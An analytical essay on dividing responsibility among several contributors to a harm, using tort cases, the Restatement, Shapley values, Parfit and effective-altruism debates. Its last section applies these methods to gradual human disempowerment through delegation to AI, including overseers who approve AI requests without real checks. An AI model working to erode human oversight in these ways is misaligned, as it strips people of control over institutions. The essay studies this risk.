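Courts sometimes decide that a loss cannot be divided. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), two companies had released different amounts of pollutant into a lake and killed the owner's fish. The Texas Supreme Court treated the loss as indivisible and held each company liable for all of it. Lando and Schweizer report that courts in other cases have divided the loss by the amount of pollutant, its toxicity or the length of exposure.

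Market-share liability applies to a different problem, where each victim's injury came from one producer but nobody can tell which. The leading case is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't identify the maker of her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would owe a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it couldn't have made those pills.

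Market-share liability resembles the proportional rule at the lake, but its justification is different. A company that sold 10 percent of the pills probably caused about 10 percent of the injuries. If it pays 10 percent of every victim's loss, its total payment roughly equals the loss its own pills caused, though it pays almost every victim the wrong amount. At the lake, by contrast, all three emitters' pollutant was in the water that killed the fish.

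### The two steps of the Restatement

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, which summarise American law and sometimes propose improvements. Judges often follow them but don't have to. The apportionment volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, published in 2000, recommends two steps. The court first divides the harm by causation into the parts that different defendants or groups of defendants caused. When it can't divide a part any further this way, it assigns everyone who caused that part a percentage of responsibility for it.

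In one of the Restatement's examples, which Ferey and Dehez discuss, a negligent driver hits a guardrail, a defective latch lets the car door open, and the passenger is thrown out. The jury has to estimate what her injuries would have been if the door had stayed shut. Suppose they would have cost 40,000 dollars instead of 100,000. The driver alone caused the first 40,000 dollars of harm, and the driver and the car's manufacturer together caused the other 60,000. If the jury finds the manufacturer 70 percent responsible for the 60,000, the manufacturer pays 42,000 dollars and the driver pays 58,000.

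If a court applied the percentages to the whole loss in one step, the manufacturer would pay 70,000 dollars, although the latch added only 60,000 dollars to the loss. The Restatement warns against the one-step method for this reason.

The English Court of Appeal reasoned in the same way in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on the bank's badly kept forecourt. Doctors at a hospital trust negligently advised an unnecessary amputation above the knee, which she had. The bank paid her £165,953 for both the fall and the amputation, then claimed a contribution from the trust. The court valued the fall at £53,945 and the amputation at £112,008, and held the bank 25 percent and the trust 75 percent responsible for the amputation. The bank's final share was therefore £81,947 and the trust's was £84,006.

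### Judgments that no group can object to

Ferey and Dehez describe these steps with a harm function v, where v(S) is the potential damage of the group S. They set two conditions for a fair judgment. Every group should pay at least its potential damage, and no group should pay more than the damage its participation added. When the payments sum to the total damage, the two conditions are equivalent, because if one group pays more than the damage it added, the remaining parties together pay less than their potential damage.

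The judgments that meet these conditions form the core, a concept the mathematician Donald Gillies introduced in 1953. The core can contain many judgments, one or none, as the lake example shows.

- In the smooth case, it contains many. One of them is the Shapley division of 6, 12 and 18 tonnes. A pays 6, for instance, which is between the 1 tonne it would have killed alone and the 11 it added.
- In the threshold case, A must pay nothing, because B and C would have killed all the fish without it. B and C may split the 36 tonnes in any way. The proportional division, in which A pays 6, is outside the core.
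- In the low-threshold case, the core is empty. C alone would have killed all 36 tonnes, and so would A and B together, so C should pay at least 36 and A and B should too. Whatever the court orders, some emitter can complain that it is paying too much.

The core therefore limits how a court may divide liability but doesn't determine a single division. If several wrongdoers were all necessary for an indivisible harm, any split is in the core. Ferey and Dehez propose starting with the Shapley value and using weighted Shapley values, with one fixed weight for each wrongdoer, when the wrongdoers differ in fault.

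### When each wrong makes the last one worse

Ferey and Dehez focus on sequential liability, in which each wrong aggravates the injury from the one before and would have caused no harm without it. Suppose a careless driver breaks a cyclist's leg, which costs her $48,000. A surgeon then botches the operation, adding $24,000, and a pharmacist gives her the wrong drug for the resulting infection, adding $18,000, for a total of $90,000.

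The driver alone would have caused damage of 48,000 dollars, and the driver and surgeon together 72,000. Without the driver there would have been no damage. Without the surgeon there would have been no infection to treat, so the driver and pharmacist would have caused only 48,000. The core requires the driver to pay at least 48,000, the surgeon at most 42,000 and the pharmacist at most 18,000. An equal split of 30,000 each would fall outside the core, because the driver would pay too little and the pharmacist too much.

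The Shapley value splits each addition equally among the wrongdoers whose acts led to it. The last row of the table instead uses weights of 1, 2 and 3, for a court that considers the pharmacist the most careless. All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Part of the damage | Total | Driver | Surgeon | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Botched operation | 24 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
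| Wrong drug | 18 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 90 | 66 | 18 | 6 |
| Weighted Shapley value | 90 | 59 | 22 | 9 |

With weights, the driver and surgeon split the 24 in the ratio 1 to 2, and all three split the 18 in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. The driver's payment falls, but never below the 48 in harm he would have caused alone.

In sequential cases, the judgments in the core are exactly the weighted Shapley values. On this basis, Ferey and Dehez claim that the weighted Shapley value is the mathematical counterpart of the Restatement's two steps. The harm function corresponds to the first step and the weights to the second. In the Webb case, the weights were 25 and 75 percent.

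The Restatement and the weighted Shapley value match less closely with three wrongdoers than with two. The Restatement lets a jury choose new percentages for each part of the damage, whereas a weighted Shapley value uses the same weights throughout. Suppose the jury finds the surgeon twice as responsible as the driver for the botched operation, but assigns the wrong drug half to the driver and half to the pharmacist. The driver then pays 65, the surgeon 16 and the pharmacist 9. The weights that reproduce these payments are 17, 16 and 33 respectively, which would make the surgeon slightly less responsible than the driver. Those weights aren't the jury's findings, so you can't infer a court's view of fault from its final figures.

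Ferey and Dehez also show that in sequential cases the Shapley value is the only full division of the damage that meets two conditions. If a wrongdoer adds no damage directly, he and the next one in the sequence must pay the same. And nobody's payment may depend on how much damage earlier wrongdoers did. If only the wrong drug had done any damage, all three wrongdoers would pay 6, and the pharmacist's payment stays at 6 whatever the others did earlier. When the 24 from the botched operation is added, the surgeon and the driver, who still adds no damage directly, must share the remaining 36 equally. This fixes the surgeon's payment at 18, and the driver pays the rest of the total damage.

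A rule that looks similar does much worse. It starts with the damage each wrongdoer added, here 90, 42 and 18, and subtracts the same amount from each so that the payments total 90. The driver then pays 70, the surgeon 22 and the pharmacist −2, which means the pharmacist receives money from the others despite having given the wrong drug. Ferey and Dehez write that this rule always gives a judgment in the core, but it doesn't when the second wrong did more damage than the third.

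Courts have had to estimate potential damage. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed electric wires that the company had negligently left exposed, and died. The New Hampshire court limited the company's liability to the value of his prospects once he was falling, since the fall would probably have killed or badly injured him anyway.

In a 1986 case, *Alpha Navigation*, a ship's crew negligently started a fire, and the dock operator sent the ship away before the fire was out. The court made the operator pay for all the further damage. The Restatement criticises this because the crew's fire was also a cause of that damage. The judgment is still in the core, since the operator paid no more than the damage it added, and the dispute is about the weights.

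### When there were more causes than necessary

The sequential model doesn't cover harms that would have happened even without some of the wrongdoers. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) sort these cases by whether each act was necessary for the harm and whether it was sufficient by itself. They calculate the Shapley shares for the two fires, the parked car and the pond, and the same formula gives the shares for the other two cases.

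| Case | What happened | Who passes the but-for test | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fires | Two campfires merge and burn down a lodge; either would have been enough | nobody | 1/2 each |
| Parked car | Three people lean on a car and it rolls off a mountain; any two would have been enough | nobody | 1/3 each |
| Bridge | A bridge collapses under 16 units; a train weighs 10, A's load 6, B's and C's 3 each | nobody | A 2/3, B and C 1/6 each |
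| Pond | 75 units of chemicals kill the salmon; firm 1 releases 50, firms 2 and 3 release 30 each | firm 1 | firm 1 2/3, the others 1/6 each |
| Push and pull | A force of 10 either way moves a car into a ravine; A pushes with 5, B pushes with 20, C pulls with 15 | A | 1/3 each |

The bridge has the same structure as the low-threshold lake, with A in the place of C. The shares are also the same as at the pond. A's load was enough to bring down the bridge, but A's share is below the whole because B and C could have done the damage without it. Firm 1's share is below the whole because its chemicals weren't enough to kill the salmon without those of another firm.

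The but-for test would make firm 1 pay for all the salmon and hold no one at the bridge liable. The Restatement avoids the second result by recommending the NESS test. Courts haven't always agreed. Lando and Schweizer contrast two cases. In one, a man died from two gunshot wounds, either of which would have killed him. His bulletproof vest was defective, but even a working one could have stopped only one of the bullets. His family won on appeal against the vest's maker. In the other, a company had leased out a car with bad brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. The court didn't hold the company responsible.

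Ferey and Dehez quote a harder case from the legal scholar Michael Green. Suppose 100 units of asbestos cause lung cancer, and 21 defendants each exposed the same worker to 5 units. Any 20 of them would have been enough, so each has a Shapley share of 1/21. If instead one defendant supplied 100 units and another supplied 5, the second defendant's share is 0, because the first dose was enough by itself. The proportional rule gives a defendant who supplied 5 units a share of 1/21 in both cases, since the dose is the same. The Restatement leaves future courts to decide whether a small dose can count as a cause by combining with part of a larger one.

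Under the Restatement, a court divides each loss separately, which supports additivity, the Shapley value's most disputed axiom. If two polluters ruin one fish farm, and one of them ruins a second farm with somebody else, an additive rule gives the same payments whether the court hears the two cases together or apart.

### Does the rule make people careful?

Lando and Schweizer turn from what is fair after the harm to whether each rule gives several injurers a reason to take care beforehand. In their example, A and B can each pollute a river in which somebody else owns fish. If both pollute, 100 fish die, and if only one does, 70 die. Preventing the pollution costs each of them the value of 49 fish, so it is best for society if both prevent it. A careful party pays no damages.

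| What the other party does | Cost of taking care | Damages for polluting, but-for | Damages for polluting, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care | 49 | 70 | 70 |
| Pollutes | 49 | 30 | 50 |

Under the but-for rule, each party will be careful if it expects the other to be, but will pollute if it expects the other to pollute, because paying for 30 fish is cheaper than prevention. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that a careful equilibrium always exists, and many economists concluded that courts didn't need to look beyond but-for causation. Lando and Schweizer identified the second, careless equilibrium. The polluters prefer it, since each pays 30 instead of 49, while the owner loses 100 fish and recovers the value of 60.

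The Shapley value removes the equilibrium in which both parties are careless. When both pollute, each pays 50, the average of 70 and 30, which is more than prevention costs. Lando and Schweizer prove more generally that if careless parties together always pay at least as much as their carelessness cost the victim, every equilibrium minimises the total cost of harm and prevention. Dividing the full harm is therefore useful for incentives as well as fairness. The but-for rule can fail when harmful acts duplicate each other, because the payments then total less than the harm. When acts reinforce each other, the rule gives good incentives but overpays the victim.

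The NESS test also passes, because it always finds at least one party liable for each thing lost. Lando and Schweizer still prefer the Shapley value, partly because of cases in which one mistake cancels another. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse forgets to give it. The patient lives but gets worse for lack of treatment. If the death would have cost 10 and the setback costs 1, the Shapley values are 5 for the doctor and −4 for the nurse. Since the nurse can't owe a negative amount, the doctor pays the whole loss of 1. Under the NESS test, the nurse pays the whole loss, because the patient would have had the setback even with a correct prescription.

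Dividing the loss according to how much each party released also makes the payments add up to the full loss, so it gives the right incentives. Lando and Schweizer recommend it over joint liability where it is feasible, because joint liability can make minor contributors pay far too much.

Their results apply to parties who act at the same time, know about each other and cause harm with certainty. Factories on the same river fit these conditions better than drivers do. If accidents are rare, a careless driver will usually be the only one at fault and can expect to pay for everything, so the careless equilibrium may disappear. Ferey and Dehez concede that their weighted Shapley values don't necessarily give the best incentives when one party acts after seeing what another did.

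### Climate damage suits at the end of 2026

No court appears to have ordered an emitter to pay a share of climate damage, so no rule for dividing that liability has yet been tested in a judgment. Most of the cases are still about whether the claims can go ahead.

In the United States, the main case is *Suncor v. Boulder*, in which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued over the local effects of climate change. Exxon Mobil and Suncor are trying to block the suit (CBS News, *Supreme Court to weigh energy companies' bid to end Boulder climate-change lawsuit*), arguing that federal law rules out such claims under state law. The Trump administration also urged the justices to end the case (Thakore and Kim, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*). The Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026. Its ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed (Kusnetz,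 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). After the hearing, Ford (2026) considered the outcome an open question in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*. If Boulder wins, the suit can continue, but a trial court would still have to decide causation and shares of liability.

Another case is closer to a jury trial. Misti Leon sued Exxon Mobil, BP, Chevron, Shell and other oil companies for wrongful death after her mother died of overheating in Washington state in June 2021, on the hottest day in the state's history. In July 2026, a judge in King County refused to dismiss the suit, as Yoder (2026) reports in *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'*.

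The two suits would lead to different problems of division. Boulder's claim is for money, and Callahan and Mankin find that heat losses are close to additive, which suggests that a court could divide much of such a loss among the companies by causation. A death is indivisible. Quilcaille and colleagues estimate that each company added only a fraction of a degree to such heatwaves, so each could argue that Leon's mother would have died even without its emissions. Their position would resemble that of the people leaning on the parked car. A court would have to accept a test like NESS to find that any company caused the death, and then choose each company's percentage of responsibility.

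In Germany, the Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya sued the energy company RWE over the danger that a glacial lake would flood his home town. He asked RWE to pay about 0.47 percent of the cost of protection, matching the company's estimated share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim because the risk to his house was too small, but it accepted that large emitters can in principle be liable under German law. The Eco-Business opinion article *Questions over climate responsibility are no longer political. They are legal* says that campaigners lost this case but not their wider fight.

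Four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari are suing the cement company Holcim in Switzerland for a proportional share, 0.42 percent, of their losses and of the cost of flood protection. In December 2025, the cantonal court in Zug agreed to hear the case, and Holcim said it would appeal.

In both European claims, the plaintiffs therefore seek several liability, with each company's share proportional to its past emissions. This is the easiest rule to defend for a harm that is close to additive, but it makes lawsuits a poor way to recover a loss. A victim who wins against RWE or Holcim still has to recover the other 99.5 percent elsewhere. Joint and several liability would let the victim recover the whole loss from one company, but that company would be paying almost entirely for others' emissions and would then have to pursue hundreds of them around the world for their shares.

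## Choosing a method by the use the share will serve

People use shares of responsibility to decide whether to act, to divide the cost of the harm afterward, and to assign blame. Someone deciding whether to act has to forecast what the other contributors will do, while a court dividing the cost already knows what they did. Blame also depends on what each contributor believed at the time. A method that suits one of these uses can therefore work badly for another.

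### Deciding whether to act

In the low-threshold case, 3 units kill all 36 tonnes of fish, and the Shapley shares are 6 tonnes for A, 6 for B and 24 for C. Suppose C could stop releasing at a cost equal to the value of 10 tonnes of fish. If A and B carry on, they still release 3 units between them, and all the fish die. Stopping alone is therefore not worthwhile for C, even though C's share of 24 tonnes exceeds the cost.

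C's choice matters only if A or B also stops. C can calculate the expected effect of stopping, which is the harm this would prevent, averaged over what the others might do. If A and B each have an independent one in three chance of stopping, the chance that at least one does is 5/9. Stopping would then save 20 tonnes on average, which makes it worthwhile for C. If their chances are one in ten each, it would save only about 7 tonnes on average, which is too little to justify stopping.

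The Shapley share of 24 tonnes is C's expected effect if it is equally likely that zero, one or two other emitters release. If C knows that A and B will both release, it has no reason to use those probabilities.

C's share gives C a reason to stop only if a liability rule makes C pay it, since C would then spend 10 to avoid paying 24.

### Parfit's miners

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the classic argument against deciding by shares. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You could join, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, in which case a fifth rescuer would take your place. If you join and all five of you stand there, each has an equal share of 20 lives. A person who maximizes their share joins, because 20 is more than 10, and ten people die needlessly.

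Equal shares also fail when nobody can replace you. Suppose rescuing a hundred miners takes four people, only four are available, and you are one of them. You could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Your equal share of the rescue is 25 lives, so by this method you should leave, but then all the miners would die.

Parfit corrects the shares by adding any increase you cause in other people's shares and subtracting any decrease. When your help is necessary, your total is 25 + 75 = 100 lives. When a fifth rescuer is available, it is 20 − 20 = 0. These totals are leave-one-out contributions, and Parfit accepts that each of the four necessary rescuers counts as saving all hundred miners. In a smaller example from *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, two of three judges vote for a debater, and the debater and both judges are each responsible for the whole victory. Totals that add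 up to more than the benefit would be a serious fault in a bill but not in a decision, because nobody needs to add them up to decide.

Overdetermined harms were harder for Parfit. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither made a difference. In 1984 he argued that each person still acts wrongly as a member of a group that together harms the man. He defined this group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. At the low-threshold lake, A with C and B with C tie for the smallest such group. Parfit noticed the same difficulty when five people stand on the platform and any four would be enough.

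He later changed his mind. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) concludes that an account of how people should act never needs to appeal to what a group does together. He compares overdetermined cases to a flat valley, where nobody can reach higher ground by moving alone. If trying for the better outcome requires no sacrifice, each person should try, because it can't make things worse and might help if others do the same. If it does require a sacrifice, people need to predict what the others will do, as C did above. Parfit accepts shares of a total as a guide only when the average effect of an act equals its marginal effect, the difference one more act makes.

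### The case for maximizing Shapley values

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that donors should maximize their Shapley values instead of their counterfactual impact. He was writing for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time.

In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have 1,000 dollars each. A joint project costs 2,000 dollars and produces 15 units of benefit. Each could instead fund a separate project that costs 1,000 dollars and produces 10 units. The table gives the total benefit.

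| | Bob funds the joint project | Bob funds his own project |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the joint project | 15 | 10 |
| Alice funds her own project | 10 | 20 |

If two donors both fund the joint project, each is counterfactually responsible for 15 units, because the project would fail if either withdrew. If they fund separate projects, each is responsible for only 10. Donors who compare these figures prefer the joint project, although it produces 5 units less in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for separate ones, so maximizing Shapley value leads to the better result.

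But a commenter on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a later blog post in favour of Shapley values, objects that they give the wrong answer when the others' decisions are already fixed. Suppose Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project. Alice's Shapley value is still 7.5 if she joins him and 10 if she doesn't. If she chooses the option with the higher value, the total falls from 15 to 10.

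Critics also reply that Alice should model the counterfactuals better. If Bob hasn't decided, she needs to estimate the chance p that he will fund the joint project. The expected total is then 10 + 5p if she funds it too, and 20 − 10p if she funds her own. She should join only if p is above two thirds. The 15 units that tempted her came from assuming Bob was certain to fund the joint project.

You can repair the Shapley value by including what each group could have achieved with its best alternative. Suppose the five people in the case of the miners with a spare rescuer arrive in random order. If you come first, second or third, you add 10 lives by going elsewhere. If you come fourth, you add 100 by completing the rescue. If you come fifth, you add 10 by going elsewhere and nothing by standing on the platform. Your average is 28 if you go and 26 if you stay, so the repaired value is higher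 for going elsewhere, which is the right choice.

However, your actual choice affects only the orders in which you come last, which are a fifth of all the orders. Your share therefore changes by a fifth of the change in lives saved. The repaired value always ranks your options the same way the total benefit does, so you could have compared the total benefits directly.

### Donors who can coordinate

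The blog post's example is Covid-19 vaccine development. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50 percent chance of success. The chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is 12.5 percent. If success is worth three times what one attempt costs, each team expects to add only 0.375 times its cost, so none tries. The commenter replies that the 12.5 percent assumes the other two teams will certainly try. If they might not, each team needs a different number.

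The table gives the expected value of success minus the total cost, for this case and for one that the commenter proposed.

| Teams that try | Chance of success | Success worth 3, attempts cost 1 each | Success worth 8, attempts cost 2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | −0.375 | 1 |

Shapley values don't lead to the best number of teams either. When success is worth 3, each of the three teams has a Shapley value of −0.125, so none tries, although one should. When success is worth 8, each has a value of a third, so all three try, although one or two would be better. Another commenter points out that a positive value shows only that trying is better than doing nothing, and a team may have better uses for its money.

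Teams with the same goal can solve the problem by talking to each other and choosing how many should try. The group then acts as a single agent, for which the Shapley value and the counterfactual impact are the same. The post's author answers that coordination isn't always possible and that big donors can't treat other funders' choices as fixed, because those funders respond to what the donors do. This is a good reason to include those responses in the forecast, just as estimates of what closing an oilfield would save include the responses of rival producers. It doesn't show that the right forecast is an average over random orders.

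### When past results are a bad guide

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticize charity evaluators' shortcut of assuming that the next dollar will do about as much good as past dollars did on average. This works for bed nets, where each net brings a similar benefit, but fails when a benefit appears only after several contributions. If moving a rock takes two people, the first worker achieves nothing alone, and a farmer who judged by that result would never hire a second.

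Oppressive customs can work the same way. Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China, partly because a family that abandoned it alone harmed its daughter's chances of marriage. It ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. Persuading a family before that point would have seemed useless or even harmful, and the whole change would have seemed to come from persuading the one family that tipped the balance.

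Côté and Steuwer say the Shapley value would in principle handle such cases, but nobody knows beforehand where the tipping point is. They conclude that evaluators can't reliably compare bed nets with campaigns against such customs, so donors may reasonably support either.

Their argument rules out the shortcut but not counterfactual reasoning. A campaign can estimate the chance that persuading another family will be decisive. Suppose there are 10,000 families and the tipping point is equally likely to be any number of them. Each family the campaign plans to persuade then has a one in 10,000 chance of being decisive, and its expected effect is an equal share of the whole benefit. If 2,000 families have already stopped and the custom survives, the chance for the next family rises to one in 8,000.

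Parfit makes a similar calculation for voting, citing an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested state has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting exceeds the burden on the voter if the better candidate would benefit each American, on average, by more than half that burden. A small chance of making a difference therefore isn't a reason to ignore an act when the stakes are large enough.

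### Dividing a bill afterwards

Once the harm has happened, it matters that the shares add up to the whole loss, because the fishermen have lost 36 tonnes and someone has to pay for them. The arguments against deciding by shares do not apply here. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy the language model GPT-2 and release it, causing 10 million units of damage in total. Each person's leave-one-out contribution is zero, while each person's Shapley value is 1 million. The equal split is fair if they release it at the same time, or if nobody knows who was first. But in his example one release does all the damage, so if the dates are known, the first person caused all of it.

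Averaging over orders also prevents people from gaining credit by waiting. Alice could wait to donate until Bob has paid and then claim all 15 units, because the project would fail without her. Her Shapley value is 7.5 no matter when she pays.

The list of contributors needs more care when the purpose is to divide a result. In another of Sempere's examples, an organization has a job that would produce 100 units of benefit, and three applicants are equally qualified. He gives the organization 75 units and each applicant 8.33. Those shares may describe how replaceable the applicants were, but the two who were not hired did none of the work. If the list includes only contributions that took place, the organization and the new employee get 50 each.

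How contributors are grouped can change their shares more than the choice of formula can. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends 60 million dollars to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity that spends 100,000 dollars on reminders that bring in 500,000 more. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at 40 cents each. If the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at 2.20 dollars each, even though the charity did the same work.

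When the shares will divide a bill, proportional shares make sense if the harm is nearly additive or comes from many small, similar acts, because they don't depend on how the acts are grouped. The Shapley value suits a few distinct acts whose combined effects a court can estimate, provided the court fixes the list of acts before anyone knows which list would lower their payment.

### Assigning blame

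Parfit denies that there is a fixed quantity of blame to divide. If two murderers each fire a shot that is enough to kill, neither deserves only half the blame of a single murderer. In his view, blame depends on what people intended and had reason to believe, so it doesn't matter whose bullet was necessary. If the two agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each made the death more likely by agreeing, and neither can use the other's shot as an excuse.

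Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame fully among its members. The paper defines the group's blame as the amount by which it could have reduced the probability of the harm, multiplied by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of acting differently and N sets how much weight cost has.

Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a committee of seven that rejects a good bill because five members vote no. One of the five thought that each of the other six had a 60 percent chance of voting yes, and that social pressure from all seven, at a total cost of 700, would raise that chance to 95 percent. The pressure would have made the bill 45 percentage points more likely to pass. Their figures imply an N of 5,000, so the group's blame is 0.453 × 0.86, or 0.39.

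Her share of that blame is 0.073, given that changing her vote would have cost her 2,000. If it would have cost only 500, her share would be 0.120. If she had thought the others had only a 40 percent chance of voting yes, the group's blame would be 0.56 and hers 0.125, because the bill would have needed more help.

Members with different beliefs therefore have shares of different totals, and the sum of these shares is meaningless. To get a full division, a judge would have to assess everyone by the same beliefs, such as those of a reasonable committee member. That would discard some of the information about individuals that makes blame different from a causal share.

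*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several rules for dividing blame within a team that performed worse than it could have. Its marginal contribution rule blames each agent for the improvement it could have made by changing only its own conduct. This makes it a leave-one-out rule that compares the agent's actual conduct with its best conduct.

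In one test, four simulated agents lose points at every step unless at least m of them make a certain move, and none ever makes that move. The table shows the total blame each rule assigns, as a percentage of the team's loss.

| Agents needed (m) | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 150 | 73 |
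| 3 | 0 | 100 | 150 | 33 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 7 |

Marginal contribution assigns each of the four agents blame for the full loss if any one of them could have prevented it, but assigns no blame if they had to cooperate to prevent it. Average participation, a rule that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose, divides what each possible group could have gained equally among the members who made a difference to that gain, then averages over all groups. The total blame it assigns never exceeds the loss, but is very small when everyone had to cooperate.

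The Shapley value has a different weakness. It can blame an agent more for doing better. Suppose your partner is performing badly. A cautious plan earns 2 points with this partner and at most 4 with any partner. An ambitious plan earns 0 with this partner but 10 with a good one. The Shapley value assigns you 3 points of blame for the cautious plan and 1 for the ambitious plan, although the cautious plan earns the team more points. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule that satisfies full division, symmetry and the null player condition can always avoid this.

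They also consider judges who don't know exactly how each agent behaved. In their simulations, applying the Shapley value to a best estimate of the agents' behaviour typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A judge can avoid this by assigning each agent the lowest blame that fits the evidence, though the total then falls short of the loss. Accepting that shortfall is reasonable when the purpose is to assign blame, because it protects agents from blame that the evidence doesn't support. If the shares were used to divide the bill, the victim would have to bear the shortfall.

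### The methods compared

The fourth column shows what happens when someone relists one act as several smaller ones.

| Method | Shares add up to the harm? | Overdetermined harm | Effect of splitting an act | Information needed | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | only in special cases, such as additive harm | can give everyone 0 | can change the total for that act | harm with and without the act | decisions when the others' acts are fixed |
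| Expected effect | not in general | depends on the chance of being decisive | can change the total for that act | harm function and a forecast of the others' acts | decisions when the others' acts are uncertain |
| NESS test | gives no amounts | identifies the causes | can change who counts as a cause | which sets of acts would have been enough | deciding who can be liable |
| Shapley value | yes | divides the whole harm | can change everyone's share | harm from every set of acts, or a sample | bills for a few distinct acts; blame, if the harm function reflects beliefs and costs |
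| Proportional share | yes | divides the whole harm | none | total harm and the size of each act | bills for additive harm or many similar acts |
| Aumann-Shapley value | yes | divides the whole harm | none, if only the combined amount matters | harm as all acts grow together, and the effect of each type of unit | bills when units differ in their effects |

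## Assigning a delegation to AI its share of lost human control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a great many delegations to AI could together deprive people of their influence over the economy, culture and the state, perhaps permanently. But if a city lets an AI system decide which job applicants to interview, it is hard to see how that delegation alone could make anybody lose control over society.

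They think institutions serve people largely because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Beliefs and customs survive only if people pass them on. If AI systems can take over all these roles, institutions can carry on without people, and much less will keep those institutions in line with what people want. Ordinary incentives can bring this about without hostile AI systems, as when a manager replaces staff to cut costs or a government automates its army because a rival has done so.

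The loss of human control is still a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped, the loss might be small, but dividing responsibility for it would be no easier.

### Why the loss would not be additive

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence the economy, culture and the state have on each other can work against people as easily as for them, so the three may not keep each other in check. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to support the people who lost theirs. This makes up for part of the economic loss, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government has also replaced its officials with AI, it has even less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite the precedent of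 states that live on oil revenue, which can be more independent of their citizens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as non-linear and caused by many agents.

Lost skills can also make delegations reinforce each other. A bank whose model has approved loans for ten years may have nobody left who can judge a borrower, so it can't check the model or replace it. A lost skill matters for control if people need it to notice that something is wrong or to take the decision back. By contrast, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that people who navigate by GPS have lost the ability to steer by the stars without losing power over their lives.

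The loss of human influence may also have thresholds. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which that influence becomes "critically compromised" as an open research question. Small losses before that point could be hard to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might detect them only after giving up their authority.

Finally, the loss may be irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI alone doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a delegation that people can end. The definition turns a gradual harm into an all-or-nothing one, which can completely change the share assigned to each delegation.

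### The acts, the comparison world and the scale

To apply the methods, we need a measure of control, and for now we can assume one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong influence, meaning that people have the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. The scale is a conceptual shorthand, and nobody has built an instrument to measure it. We multiply it by 100 to get points of control.

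The contributing acts are delegations, and v(S) is the number of points people would have lost by a given date if only the delegations in S had taken place. In the comparison world, a person makes the decision instead, so a delegation's share depends on what that person would have done. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them without real checks. It also describes the "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation puts people without meaningful control into the chain of decisions merely to absorb the liability. If the person in the comparison world would have approved whatever the software suggested, removing the delegation saves almost no points, and its share is close to zero.

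Suppose instead that the person has the time, the information and the authority to say no. This may be unrealistic with the present number of staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the AI company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. So the comparison world has to include either more staff or less output.

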